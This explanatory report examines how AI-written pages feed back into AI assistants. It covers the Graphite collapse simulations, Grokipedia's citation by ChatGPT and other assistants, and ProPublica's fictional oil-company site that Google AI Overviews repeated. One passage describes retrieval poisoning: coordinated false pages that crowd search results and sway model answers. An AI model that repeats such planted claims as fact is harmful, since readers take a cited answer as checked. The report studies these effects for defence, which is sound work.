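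Suppose the models get a date wrong, but a human-written page with the right date is third in the results. A reader who checks the sources can catch the error. Each round then adds five more texts, most of which repeat the wrong date, and eventually the human-written page falls too far down the results for the reader to see. The answer was already wrong, so average accuracy doesn't change, but the reader can no longer find the right date. In later rounds, fewer than 1% of questions switched between right and wrong answers.

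Unlike Yu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues measured diversity directly with Self-BLEU, a score that rises when texts share more word sequences. The loss of diversity was clearest in an additional BM25 run, even though the models in it became stronger over time. On Natural Questions, the score for the top five results rose from 27.5 to 78.2 over ten rounds, and the share of those results written by humans fell from 77.7% to 5.8%. The share of correct answers still rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, probably because the models were stronger.

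Chen and colleagues also tested false pages, with much worse results than NAVER's. They chose one wrong answer per question and had each of the five models write a text supporting it. With the dense retrievers, these texts took 49% to 74% of the top five places. On two of the datasets, the false answer then appeared in more responses than the correct one, and its influence lasted through the later rounds. The models were older and read only five texts, which may explain some of the difference. But the false texts also agreed with one another, which NAVER's design did not require of its misleading pages. The NAVER experiment found almost no misleading citations, but this is weak evidence that assistants would resist several pages repeating the same false claim.

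Yu and colleagues suggest screening pages before they enter an index, but they didn't test this. Chen and colleagues tried two filters on the search results. The first used an AI-text detector to remove machine-written texts. After ten rounds on Natural Questions, more than 30% of the top five results were still human-written, but answer accuracy fell on all four datasets, by more than 14% on TriviaQA, perhaps because the detector also removed useful human texts. The second filter removed texts that overlapped too much with the rest. It maintained or improved accuracy but did little to preserve the share of human-written results. With either filter, that share still fell in every round, though more slowly than without one.

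## When an assistant retrieves articles written from its own answers: the Graphite simulations

People sometimes publish what an assistant tells them. A marketer might ask ChatGPT for the best project-management tools and turn the reply into an online article that ChatGPT may find the next time someone asks. *Spiral of Silence* simulated a similar loop with older models and questions that have short factual answers. Druck and Smith ran their simulation with newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using questions on which reasonable answers differ, to see whether the answers would become more alike.

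### The loop and its three variants

Each simulation began with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited when answering a question in January 2026. A model received the question with text from these pages, in random order and without web addresses, and answered it ten times. The same model then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, called self-authored references, under instructions not to change the answer. In the next round, the model answered the question ten more times with one or more of these articles among its sources.

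The three variants differ in how quickly the articles come to outnumber the original sources. In Replace All, the model turns its answers into enough articles to replace every source in each of ten rounds. In Replace One, a single article replaces one original page per round, so no originals remain after about ten of the twenty rounds. In Search, the originals stay in a pool that gains one article per round, and a retriever picks the ten most relevant extracts from it. Search is the most realistic variant because an article is used only if the retriever picks it, but after thirty rounds the articles outnumber ten originals by almost three to one.

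As a control, Druck and Smith ran the procedure without adding any articles. The answers varied from round to round, as expected from a model whose word choice is partly random, but they didn't collapse.

"Collapse" has two definitions here. For questions that compare named things, a round counts as collapsed if all ten answers name exactly the same things, even if the order and wording differ. More general questions have no list of names to compare, so GPT-5.2 compares the answers in pairs, and the round counts as collapsed if all the pairs it checks are paraphrases. To save money, it checks only 10 of the 45 possible pairs. This seldom matters, because if nine answers agree and one doesn't, the sample misses the odd one out only about 8% of the time.

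### From varied answers to a single list

One question was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a live-streaming site.) GPT-5.2 started with six pages, including a Wikipedia list and several articles from gaming and technology sites. In round 1, all ten answers named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie. Ninja also appeared often. By round 5 of Replace One, self-authored articles had replaced four of the six pages, and all ten answers named the same streamers, including xQc but not Ninja. The list stayed the same for the rest of the run.

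When Druck and Smith ran this question nine times, different streamers stayed on the list each time. Who stays depends partly on which answers happen to become articles, so the loop doesn't gradually find the streamers most sources consider best.

They compare the process to rolling a die ten times and then reweighting it to match the results. If no roll is a two, the new die can never land on two. But chance alone would work slowly. Suppose that $n$ articles replace all the sources, that a share $p$ of them mention a certain video game, and that the model mentions the game in the same share of its answers. Two answers then disagree about whether to include the game with probability $2p(1-p)$. If the answers become the next round's articles and $p'$ is the new share, the expected disagreement is

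$E[2p'(1-p')]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)2p(1-p)$

With ten articles, disagreement falls by only a tenth per round. For a game that half of the answers mention, disagreement would fall from 50% in round 1 to about 33% in round 5. In a real Replace All run on the best video games of all time, the answers agreed on whether to mention each game by round 5.

The model must therefore exaggerate whatever is common in its sources, and there is direct evidence of this. Names generally appeared in a larger share of the answers than of the sources, and a name in five of ten sources appeared in about as many answers as a name in all ten. The model can also drop a name that was once in every answer. Half-Life was in all ten of the first answers about video games and in none by round 10. Across the simulations, about 7% to 10% of the names that started in every answer were gone by the end.

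### How often the answers collapsed

Of the 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. The paper's figures imply that 126 (8.2%) had already collapsed in round 1, before the model had read any of its own articles. The table gives the share of questions that had collapsed in the first and last rounds.

| Variant and model | Comparison questions | First round | Last round | General questions | First round | Last round |
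|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3.0% | 88.1% | 57 | 29.8% | 91.2% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3.0% | 88.1% | 57 | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 3.3% | 80.0% | 45 | 6.7% | 68.9% |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 1.7% | 91.7% | 45 | 11.1% | 97.8% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 2.0% | 77.2% | 57 | 31.6% | 75.4% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | 742 | 7.0% | 73.9% | 102 | 7.8% | 83.3% |

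The 79.6% figure mostly describes OpenAI's models. All 210 Gemini and Claude simulations used Replace One, not the more realistic Search setup. In those simulations, Gemini collapsed less often and more slowly than Claude. Collapse is clearly not limited to one company's models, but nobody knows how often Gemini or Claude would collapse if their articles had to compete for retrieval.

Answers began to converge almost immediately. In round 2 of Replace One, when the model had read a single self-authored article among five to ten sources, 22.8% of the comparison questions had collapsed, up from 3.0%. Replacing all the sources raised the figure to only 28.7%. For general questions, the figures were 50.9% and 64.9%, though many of those questions had collapsed from the start. Small differences between the two variants mean little, because 12 of the 57 general questions started out collapsed in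 one variant and 17 in the other, even though both first rounds used the same procedure and questions.

A money-saving rule may have slightly raised the figures in the last row of the table. Those runs stopped once every pair of answers that GPT-5.2 checked had matched for four rounds in a row, though the answers could have diverged again in later rounds. The narrowing was still large by a measure without an all-or-nothing cut-off. In one of these large experiments, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22% to 89%.

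Questions whose first answers were long and named many different things collapsed less often, but the tendency was weak. Among comparison questions, the number of different names explains about 12% of the variation in whether a question collapsed.

It isn't clear how much of the lost variety was worth having. Someone who asks only once about streamers sees one list anyway, and some of the difference between lists is noise. The loss matters more across all users, because everyone would get the same list, and a streamer who fell off it would disappear from every answer. The simulations measured how varied the answers were, not whether the final lists were better or worse than the first ones.

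### Why a single article had so much influence

Machine-written sources alone don't explain the collapse. GPTZero classified 39.7% of the original pages for the comparison questions in Replace One as machine-written, yet only 3% of those questions started out collapsed. Druck and Smith therefore compared citation rates in round 2 of Replace One, when the sources were one self-authored article and the remaining originals. The rate was 38.9% for self-authored articles, 9.4% for machine-written originals and 7.4% for human-written ones. These rates appear to be each source's share of the citations in an answer, since one article and seven or eight originals at these rates add up to about 100%. If the model had cited all its sources equally, each share would have been about 12%.

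The self-authored articles might have been cited more often because they were better sources. As a check, GPT-5.2 scored every source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The self-authored articles scored higher than the originals on most of them, including by 1.23 points for answering the question directly and 0.78 for relevance. They tied on accuracy and scored slightly lower on specificity. Among sources with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the citation rate was still 38.2% for the 75 self-authored articles and 13.3% for the 118 originals.

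A regression took all eight scores into account at once:

$\text{citation rate}=\alpha+\beta_1\,\text{self}+\beta_2\,\text{machine}+\sum_{k=1}^{8}\gamma_k\,\text{score}_k$

Here "self" is 1 for a self-authored article and 0 otherwise, and "machine" is 1 for an original page that the detector classified as machine-written. The estimate for $\beta_1$ was 0.26 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.29), so self-authorship added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate at equal quality scores. The estimate for $\beta_2$ was −0.01, not significantly different from zero. Without adjustment, the citation rate was about 31 points higher for self-authored articles than for the originals, so the quality scores account for only about 5 of those points.

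The second estimate is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.2 Chat doesn't favour machine-written pages as such when choosing what to cite. Detector errors could hide a small effect, but not one close to 26 points.

The first estimate is weaker evidence that the model favours its own writing, because a self-authored article also summarises the other sources to answer the same question. Such a summary can support nearly every sentence of the next answer, while a page about one streamer can support only one or two. GPT-5.2 scored each page separately, so its scores don't measure how much of the other pages' content a page contains. A person's summary of the same sources might have received as many citations. Druck and Smith say they can't tell whether the model favours its articles for their content or their style, and suggest testing articles by other models and articles that give a different answer.

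### Earlier tests of whether models favour their own text

They cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, for the idea of self-bias. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 judged summaries of news articles and tended to prefer their own to those by people or other models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 favoured their own summaries more strongly after further training made them better at recognising those summaries. On one of the two datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred another author's summary when it was falsely labelled as theirs.

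Later work casts doubt on how large this preference is. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better will sometimes wrongly pick its own, just as it would sometimes wrongly pick another model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared models' votes for their own answers with a baseline for such mistakes over 37,448 pairs, and only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded that baseline. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) mentions two other explanations from the literature: that strong models prefer their own answers because those answers are better, and that judges favour text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it.

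Judging which text is better is also a different task from using one as a source. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on both tasks in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Each model paraphrased human-written passages that contained the answer to a question. Both models rated the quality of the paraphrases higher than that of the originals. But when they had to answer the question from two correct passages and identify which one they had used, neither clearly favored its own text, and the order of the passages had more effect.

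The result changed when a model wrote a passage specifically for the question and its answer, rather than paraphrasing an existing one. GPT-3.5 then chose the tailored passage 86% of the time on one dataset and 75% on the other, while Llama 2 chose it only 38% and 57% of the time. These figures come from only 100 passages per dataset, but GPT-3.5's choices fit the idea that tailoring matters more than authorship. The self-authored articles in the Graphite simulations are tailored in the same way.

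A preference for generated text can also lead to wrong answers. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2 with one model-written passage and one from Wikipedia, only one of which led to the right answer. When only the Wikipedia passage did, no model got more than about 22% of the questions right, although each had answered all of them correctly from that passage alone. The models also favoured passages by other models, though usually less than their own.

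The researchers found two likely reasons. The generated passages resembled the question more closely, and they were complete, while software had cut the Wikipedia text into pieces of about 100 words. In one test where the generated passage was wrong, GPT-3.5 followed it in about 88% of the cases where its answer came from one of the two passages. This fell to about 74% when the researchers shortened the generated passages as well. Similarly, in Druck and Smith's simulations, the Search variant collapsed less often when the retriever returned smaller extracts.

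Much of the 26-point advantage probably comes from giving a complete answer to the exact question, with self-preference adding to it. If so, the loop doesn't depend on a model retrieving its own articles. ChatGPT's answers could also converge on an article that Gemini or a person wrote for the same question.

### How far the simulations resemble the web

The simulations add no outside pages after the first round. On the web, people and other models would keep publishing, and events would change the answers. For example, a list of the best streamers needs new names every year. Druck and Smith left out new outside pages because including them would have required many more assumptions, such as how much new writing appears and how varied it is. Their collapse rates therefore describe a web where the only new pages on a question come from the assistant's own answers.

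The loop also requires someone to publish the model's answer unchanged, and a search engine to return the article for the same question. Replace All and Replace One assume both. The Search variant tests retrieval, and the retriever picked self-authored articles more often than chance. But it chose from a few dozen pages by relevance alone, while a real search engine chooses from a huge index and may also weigh a site's reputation.

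In each run, one model writes the answers and the articles and then reads those articles. On the web, articles come from several models, and publishers often tell the model what to include. For example, brands publish lists in which they rank themselves first. These lists are biased in different directions, which could slow the convergence.

The choice of questions also limits the results. Comparison questions, which marketers target, make up 76% of the runs, and some of them came from Graphite's own tool for tracking prompts. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because the answers to those should agree. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* makes the same point using the question of who won the 2024 Super Bowl.

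Graphite's marketing business could gain customers if brands fear dropping out of AI answers. *AI Search Collapse*, Graphite's web version of the paper, lists Druck as the company's chief AI officer, Smith as its founder and chief executive, and Adobe and Upwork among its clients. However, the two researchers rejected several settings that would have produced faster collapse, such as very short articles, and published their raw data. They ran almost every question only once per setting because a run often cost $5 or more, but with 1,528 runs the overall rate isn't due to chance.

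Nobody has shown that this kind of collapse is happening on the live web, and Druck and Smith don't claim to have. Their first rounds suggest that it was not widespread in January 2026. Those rounds used pages that assistants were actually citing, many of them machine-written, and the models still gave varied answers to about 95% of the comparison questions. The answers could have become somewhat less varied by then without collapsing. Asking ChatGPT the same questions every few months and measuring whether its answers become more alike would test this directly. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company is constantly refining its search indexing and ranking, which doesn't establish whether it does anything about pages made from ChatGPT's own answers.

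### Knowledge collapse

A model's answer can also spread through pages that people write themselves. Druck and Smith give the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them without its help. An AI-text detector would correctly classify the article as human, but the list of films came from the model. If many writers do this, an assistant may cite ten human authors who all got their films from the same model, which is a form of circular citation. Writers who all rely on the first few Google results can cause the same problem without AI, though more slowly, because each article takes more work.

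This is one way knowledge collapse could happen. Andrew Peterson used the term in a paper on AI to mean that people increasingly get their knowledge through models that pass on only a narrow part of it. There is some evidence that people's ideas converge when they use a model. Axios describes research at the Wharton business school in which people who worked with ChatGPT had stronger ideas individually, but their ideas tended to be similar to each other's.

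The term reached the news in October 2026 with *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026), whose headline warns of a "vicious cycle" that could cause global knowledge collapse. The story followed a University of Copenhagen press release from a week earlier, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). It is almost certainly based on the study described in that release, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025). An earlier version of the paper had the more alarming title *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*. The news story, the press release and the paper therefore amount to one piece of evidence.

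Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, with 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. Software split the responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. If $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$, the diversity of a model's claims about a topic is

$D=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$

This can be read as the number of equally common claims that would be just as diverse. Four claims that each make up a quarter of the total give a diversity of 4. If one makes up 85% and the other three 5% each, the diversity is only 1.8.

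GPT-5 had the most diverse output of any model, with an average score of 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher. The University of Copenhagen said that GPT-5 provides at least 18.7% less varied information than Google, but GPT-5's score is only about 16% lower. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers' method tends to underestimate the diversity of the search results. However, hardly anyone reads 40 pages about a topic, so the comparison better reflects what a whole population could find than what one person sees.

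Wright and colleagues found that the diversity of claims rose in most model families between 2023 and 2025, which they call a positive finding. Letting models read web pages also made their answers more diverse, raising the average score by about 70%, from roughly 940 to 1,600. Retrieval helped most on topics where the search results were themselves diverse. The study contains no feedback loop and doesn't show a collapse or a vicious cycle.

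The Graphite loop would destroy that benefit, because retrieval can't add variety if the retrieved pages repeat the model's own answers. Wright and colleagues warn of this and recommend limiting the amount of machine-written text in the collections that models search. They didn't test how much of this text would cancel the benefit. Their models read ordinary Google results, which probably included some machine-written pages, and the answers still became more varied.

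## Grokipedia: an AI-written encyclopedia as a source for other assistants

The Graphite simulations assume that someone publishes a model's answers and that an assistant later retrieves them. Grokipedia is a large real example of something similar. Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, writes the articles in this online encyclopedia, and other companies' assistants cite them. xAI is open about Grok's authorship, so identifying the articles as machine-written doesn't require an AI-text detector.

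xAI launched the site on 27 October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had 885,279 articles the next day, compared with more than 7 million in the English Wikipedia. Musk had long called Wikipedia "woke" and supported accusations that it leans left. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, quotes his promise that Grokipedia would exceed it "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy".

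### How Grok writes and corrects the articles

Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete". xAI has given little detail about how Grok chooses its sources.

Readers can change an article only by suggesting an edit through a form, which Grok then accepts or rejects. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) covers 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. Grok's own automated systems made 57.8% of them. In the first few months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. Some suggestions were attempts to slant an article politically, and anyone who gets one accepted may also reach ChatGPT users.

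Around 24 April 2026 the reviews stopped, and by August 13,002 suggestions were awaiting review. The articles seem to have stopped changing too. DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found that none of the text had changed. One of the pending suggestions was that SpaceX had gone public in June, so an assistant that relied on Grokipedia's SpaceX article in July could have described it as a private company. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

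### What Grokipedia takes from Wikipedia

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), of Cornell Tech, downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia in its first days. Of the articles, 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. The researchers split each article into short overlapping passages, converted these to vectors as a dense retriever does, and compared them with passages from the matching Wikipedia article. The average cosine similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the rest.

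These figures are similarity scores, not percentages of copied text. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, a study by Law at Ahrefs, found an average similarity of about 0.62 even between Grokipedia pages and random Wikipedia pages. Law may have used a different model to produce the vectors, but a score of 0.77 leaves room for a good deal of rewriting. Grok rewrote articles on controversial topics the most. Among articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, 93% had no notice, compared with 44% of all articles.

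Grokipedia articles without a notice can still be copied from Wikipedia. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India has no notice, but it repeats Wikipedia's text word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Readers usually can't detect the copying from Grokipedia's references either, because only about one in 100,000 of them pointed to Wikipedia or its sister projects. If an assistant cites both encyclopedias for the same fact, the citation may be circular. Copied errors can also remain in Grokipedia after Wikipedia fixes them. An error fixed in June 2026 would have stayed in Grokipedia until at least the autumn.

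### Grokipedia's own sources

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of 880 frequently discussed websites with a verdict on each. Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to compare Wikipedia's references with Grokipedia's. Sites that the editors consider generally reliable received 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while generally unreliable ones received 2.9% and 5.4%. The share of articles with at least one blacklisted source was 0.6% on Wikipedia and 5.5% on Grokipedia. Part of that ninefold difference arises because Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources overall, which gives its articles more chances to include a blacklisted one. Blacklisted sites received only about one in a thousand of Grokipedia's citations, but that was nearly four times their share on Wikipedia.

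Musk built Grokipedia because he rejects the judgement of Wikipedia's editors, so its poor result on their list is unsurprising. But it also did badly on a separate set of ratings that combines several expert assessments of news sites. The lowest-rated sites made up three times as large a share of citations in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. They included the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, with 42 citations, and the conspiracy site InfoWars, with 34, neither of which Wikipedia cited. Most of the sources in both encyclopedias appear on neither list, so their quality is unknown.

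Grokipedia also cites Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 references to conversations with the chatbot that people had shared on X, Musk's social network, or roughly one citation in 40,000. In one conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. Grok replied with a list of allegations and described some of them as speculative. The first section of Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt includes one claim from this reply and cites the conversation. This resembles the self-authored references in the Graphite simulations, although here the model's earlier answer is a chat instead of an article.

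*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; revised October 2026) compares 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts as of September 2026. Of the Grokipedia articles, 29 cited Grokipedia itself, with 269 such citations in total. None of the 69 articles sampled from November 2025 did, but at the September rate a sample that small would contain no such articles about 13% of the time, so the practice may not be new.

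The two papers seem to disagree about which encyclopedia cites more scholarship. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that academic works made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. They classified each cited work rather than the website hosting it, so a scholarly book on Google Books counted as academic. This is the better measure, although their study covers only prominent topics.

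### How often other assistants cite it

The Guardian reported on the citations in January 2026 in *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, which Ammon News republished. Its journalists asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. Days later, Hart's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reported much larger counts from Ahrefs. The last column of the table converts them to a common scale.

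| Assistant | Prompts | Answers that cited Grokipedia | Per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.6 million | 263,000 | 19,300 |
| Gemini | 9.5 million | 8,600 | 905 |
| Copilot | 14 million | 7,700 | 550 |
| AI Overviews | 120 million | 567 | 4.7 |
| Perplexity | 14 million | 2 | 0.14 |

By this count, about 1.9% of ChatGPT's answers cited Grokipedia. Hart also reports that the marketing platform Profound estimated Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's daily citations at 0.01% to 0.02%. That is about a hundred times lower, but Ahrefs counted answers and Profound counted citations, and one answer can have many citations. In the Northwestern audit, ChatGPT cited about 15 different pages per question. If each of the 263,000 answers cited Grokipedia once among 15 sources, its share of citations would be 1.9% divided by 15, or 0.13%.

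This is still about seven to thirteen times Profound's estimate. Different denominators could explain the whole gap only if ChatGPT cited between 100 and 190 sources per answer. The rest probably comes from different prompts, since a company that mostly tracks questions about brands would find fewer encyclopedia citations than one that tracks many factual questions. Different dates may also contribute, because the share Profound measured had been rising since mid-November.

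ChatGPT probably links to Grokipedia in well under 1.9% of answers in everyday use, because Ahrefs' prompts must lead to a search far more often than ordinary ones. Ahrefs found the English Wikipedia alone in 2.9 million of the same answers, or 21%, whereas Similarweb's data show that only 6.8% of American prompts led to any citations even in May 2026. The Guardian's nine citations don't give a rate, because the journalists chose the questions.

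In the Northwestern audit, Copilot cited the highest share of machine-written pages and ChatGPT the lowest, but ChatGPT cited Grokipedia about 35 times as often as Copilot did. How often an assistant cites Grokipedia is evidently a poor guide to how much machine-written text it uses overall.

Law attributes the low figure for AI Overviews to their dependence on Google's ordinary results, where Grokipedia ranked much lower than Wikipedia. ChatGPT seems to give Grokipedia more prominence. Jim Yu, who runs the analytics firm BrightEdge, told Hart that ChatGPT often lists it among the first sources, while AI Overviews usually place it beside several others.

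### Citation rates in late 2026

The latest public count appears to be Law's from March 2026, which Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) was still using in October. In Law's count, Grokipedia had 356,200 citations across six AI products and Wikipedia had 24.9 million, 70 times as many. The ratio in January was 11 to 1, but that was for ChatGPT alone, so the two figures don't show that Grokipedia declined relative to Wikipedia. Most of Wikipedia's citations in the March count came from AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. Wikipedia had 1,615 times as much traffic from search engines, so Grokipedia received about 23 times as many AI citations per search visit as Wikipedia.

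Some evidence suggests that Grokipedia has become less visible in Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reported in February that the site's rankings were dropping quickly after a peak in January. The marketing firm Stan Ventures estimates that mentions of Grokipedia in AI Overviews fell from 1,000 a day on 10 January to 132 on 1 April. Its data can't be very precise, since they show the first mentions in early October 2025, before Grokipedia existed.

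ChatGPT's citations can change within weeks, so January's rate is a poor guide to the present one. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share fell from 3.83% to 0.52% in August. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports drops of up to 90% for major publishers whose Google rankings had stayed stable. In October, Southern (2026) found in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that government and research sites had moved up in ChatGPT's American citations while explainer sites had moved down. A similar shift would probably reduce citations of an encyclopedia. But Grokipedia had grown to about 6 million articles by August, so it may now have a page for many more obscure questions. Finding out which effect is larger would require running Ahrefs' prompts again.

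### Two claims that reached ChatGPT's answers

One of the Guardian's examples concerns MTN-Irancell, an Iranian telecommunications company. Grokipedia makes stronger claims than Wikipedia about the company's ties to the Iranian government. When the Guardian asked about this, ChatGPT stated, citing Grokipedia, that the company has links to the office of Iran's supreme leader. The Guardian doesn't say that this is false. But a reader would not learn from the answer that Wikipedia's account is more cautious, and would have to follow the references in the Grokipedia article to find out what the claim is based on.

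In the other example, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia for false details about the historian Richard Evans, who was an expert witness against the Holocaust denier David Irving in Irving's libel case. The Guardian had already debunked those details, so either Grokipedia had not corrected them or ChatGPT was reading an older copy of the page.

ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the journalists asked it to repeat well-known falsehoods about the HIV/AIDS epidemic, the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, or media bias against Donald Trump, which are subjects that many other pages cover. It did cite Grokipedia on the salaries of Iran's Basij militia, which few other pages cover. The Ahrefs count fits this pattern, because the 263,000 answers cited about 95,000 different Grokipedia pages, an average of fewer than three answers per page. Topics with so little coverage are close to a data void,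 and few readers know enough about them to notice a mistake.

### The companies' replies and the case for Grokipedia

OpenAI told the Guardian that ChatGPT's search "aims to draw from a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints". The company said it filters out links associated with severe harm, has programmes against low-credibility information, and shows its sources so that users can judge them. A wrong detail about a historian would hardly count as severe harm, so users have to do much of the checking. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher, told the Guardian that a citation may have the opposite effect, because readers assume ChatGPT has vetted the source.

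Perplexity told Hart that accuracy was its main advantage in search but would not discuss the risks of citing AI-generated material. Google declined to comment. Claude had also cited Grokipedia, according to anecdotal reports, and Anthropic declined to answer on the record. xAI's full reply to the Guardian was "Legacy media lies."

Grokipedia could help fill Wikipedia's gaps and correct its biases, since a model can read far more than Wikipedia's volunteers can. Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, thinks Grokipedia adds useful context and can bring balance to articles that need it. Competition from Grokipedia may also improve Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, which found that people edited articles more after a Grokipedia counterpart appeared.

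Grokipedia's weak point is accuracy. Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him, though it dwelt on trivial events and included no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's article was eight times as long and had 32 errors, or one every 175 words, yet it was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. A second Grokipedia article confused him with a baseball player of the same name. Adair checked articles about only one person, but few other readers could have checked them as thoroughly.

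### Known authorship and the choice of sources

Grokipedia's articles are all on one domain, unlike the scattered machine-written pages in the Northwestern audit, so a company could exclude them with a single rule. The difficulty of detecting machine-written text therefore can't explain why assistants cite Grokipedia. OpenAI either decided to allow the site or never made a decision about it, and its reply about a broad range of viewpoints doesn't make clear which.

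The differences between assistants suggest that citing Grokipedia is avoidable. Perplexity cited it twice in 14 million prompts, which could reflect a deliberate block or a ranking system that happens to place the site low. Hart reports that Perplexity's and Gemini's citations had both dropped sharply since the month before, which would fit either explanation.

Grokipedia's record on sources and corrections is a better reason to exclude it than machine authorship, and would apply equally to an encyclopedia that people wrote. Machine authorship alone would be a weak reason, since many of the site's articles are accurate and some are clearer than Wikipedia's. An assistant could also keep using Grokipedia but tell readers that a model wrote the page, avoid counting it as a second source beside Wikipedia, and open the article's references before repeating a serious allegation such as the one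 about MTN-Irancell.

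## A fictional oil company and 50,000 pages of invented statistics: how false pages gain support

Unlike Grokipedia, the website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals gave visitors no hint that a model wrote it. It described a company with more than 850 employees and six oil storage hubs around the world. The description appears to be fiction, but Google's AI Overviews repeated it as fact.

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, wrote about the site in July 2026 after finding it while finishing a story about America First Refining, a Texas start-up that had secretly received money from Donald Trump Jr. After weeks of reading lawsuits and property records, the reporters believed that the start-up's chief executive, John Calce, was an obscure businessman who had failed for years to fund a single refinery. Then they looked up another company he had incorporated, Brownsville Energy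 Storage Terminals. The site made it look like a multinational with storage for 28 million barrels of oil, so either the reporters had missed a large business or the site was wrong.

### How the reporters established the truth

The reporters searched for the company's executives. They found nothing online about the chief executive or the chief technology officer, though both names were common enough to make a search difficult. They couldn't find the vice president for sustainability either, and her name was more distinctive. The site's LinkedIn links were dead. Its Texas phone numbers didn't work, and were listed elsewhere online as those of a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a gynaecologist's office. The numbers for the Netherlands, Singapore and China didn't work either. In the site's code, the reporters found a leftover message saying that its maker could request a missing feature in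 the "next prompt". The domain dated from 2026 and led to Hostinger, a company that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.

When the reporters searched for the company by name, Google's AI Overviews instead gave a long summary that seemed to confirm it was genuine. They also searched for an award the company claimed to have won, without including the company's name. The Overview listed Brownsville among the recent notable recipients and credited its rapid expansion. This second answer could do more damage than the first, because looking up an award is a sensible way to check a company, and anyone who tried it would have found what looked like outside confirmation. The only source ProPublica reports for the award claim is the company's own website.

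The limited liability company is real, but nobody has publicly identified who made the website or why. A lawyer for America First Refining gave ProPublica a letter to Hostinger, dated 24 June, that demanded the removal of the firm's office address from the site and denied any connection with the site. The article quotes no separate denial from Calce or the storage company. Hostinger suspended the site and the account behind it after the reporters asked about it. Emails to the site's press contact bounced. The reporters suggest that a stranger may have found the company in public records, that someone may have published a test site by mistake, or that the site may have been meant to convince a particular reader.

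The leftover message makes it very likely that a model wrote most of the text. That alone would have been weak evidence that the site was false, since honest small businesses use the same kind of website builder. The reporters showed that the site was false by checking facts outside it, such as whether anyone answered the phones.

### What a second source is worth

Without those checks, a reader could have counted the website and the two Overviews as three sources in agreement. This is circular citation, which journalists and intelligence analysts call circular reporting. It requires only one original source and someone who repeats its claim without checking it.

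Sometimes someone adds a claim to Wikipedia without a source, a journalist copies it, and an editor later cites the journalist's article as the source. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis". In 2008, an American student added an invented name, "Brazilian aardvark", to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers and a book from a university press used the name, and Wikipedia then cited one of the newspapers. Wikipedia tells its editors not to cite sources that rely on Wikipedia.

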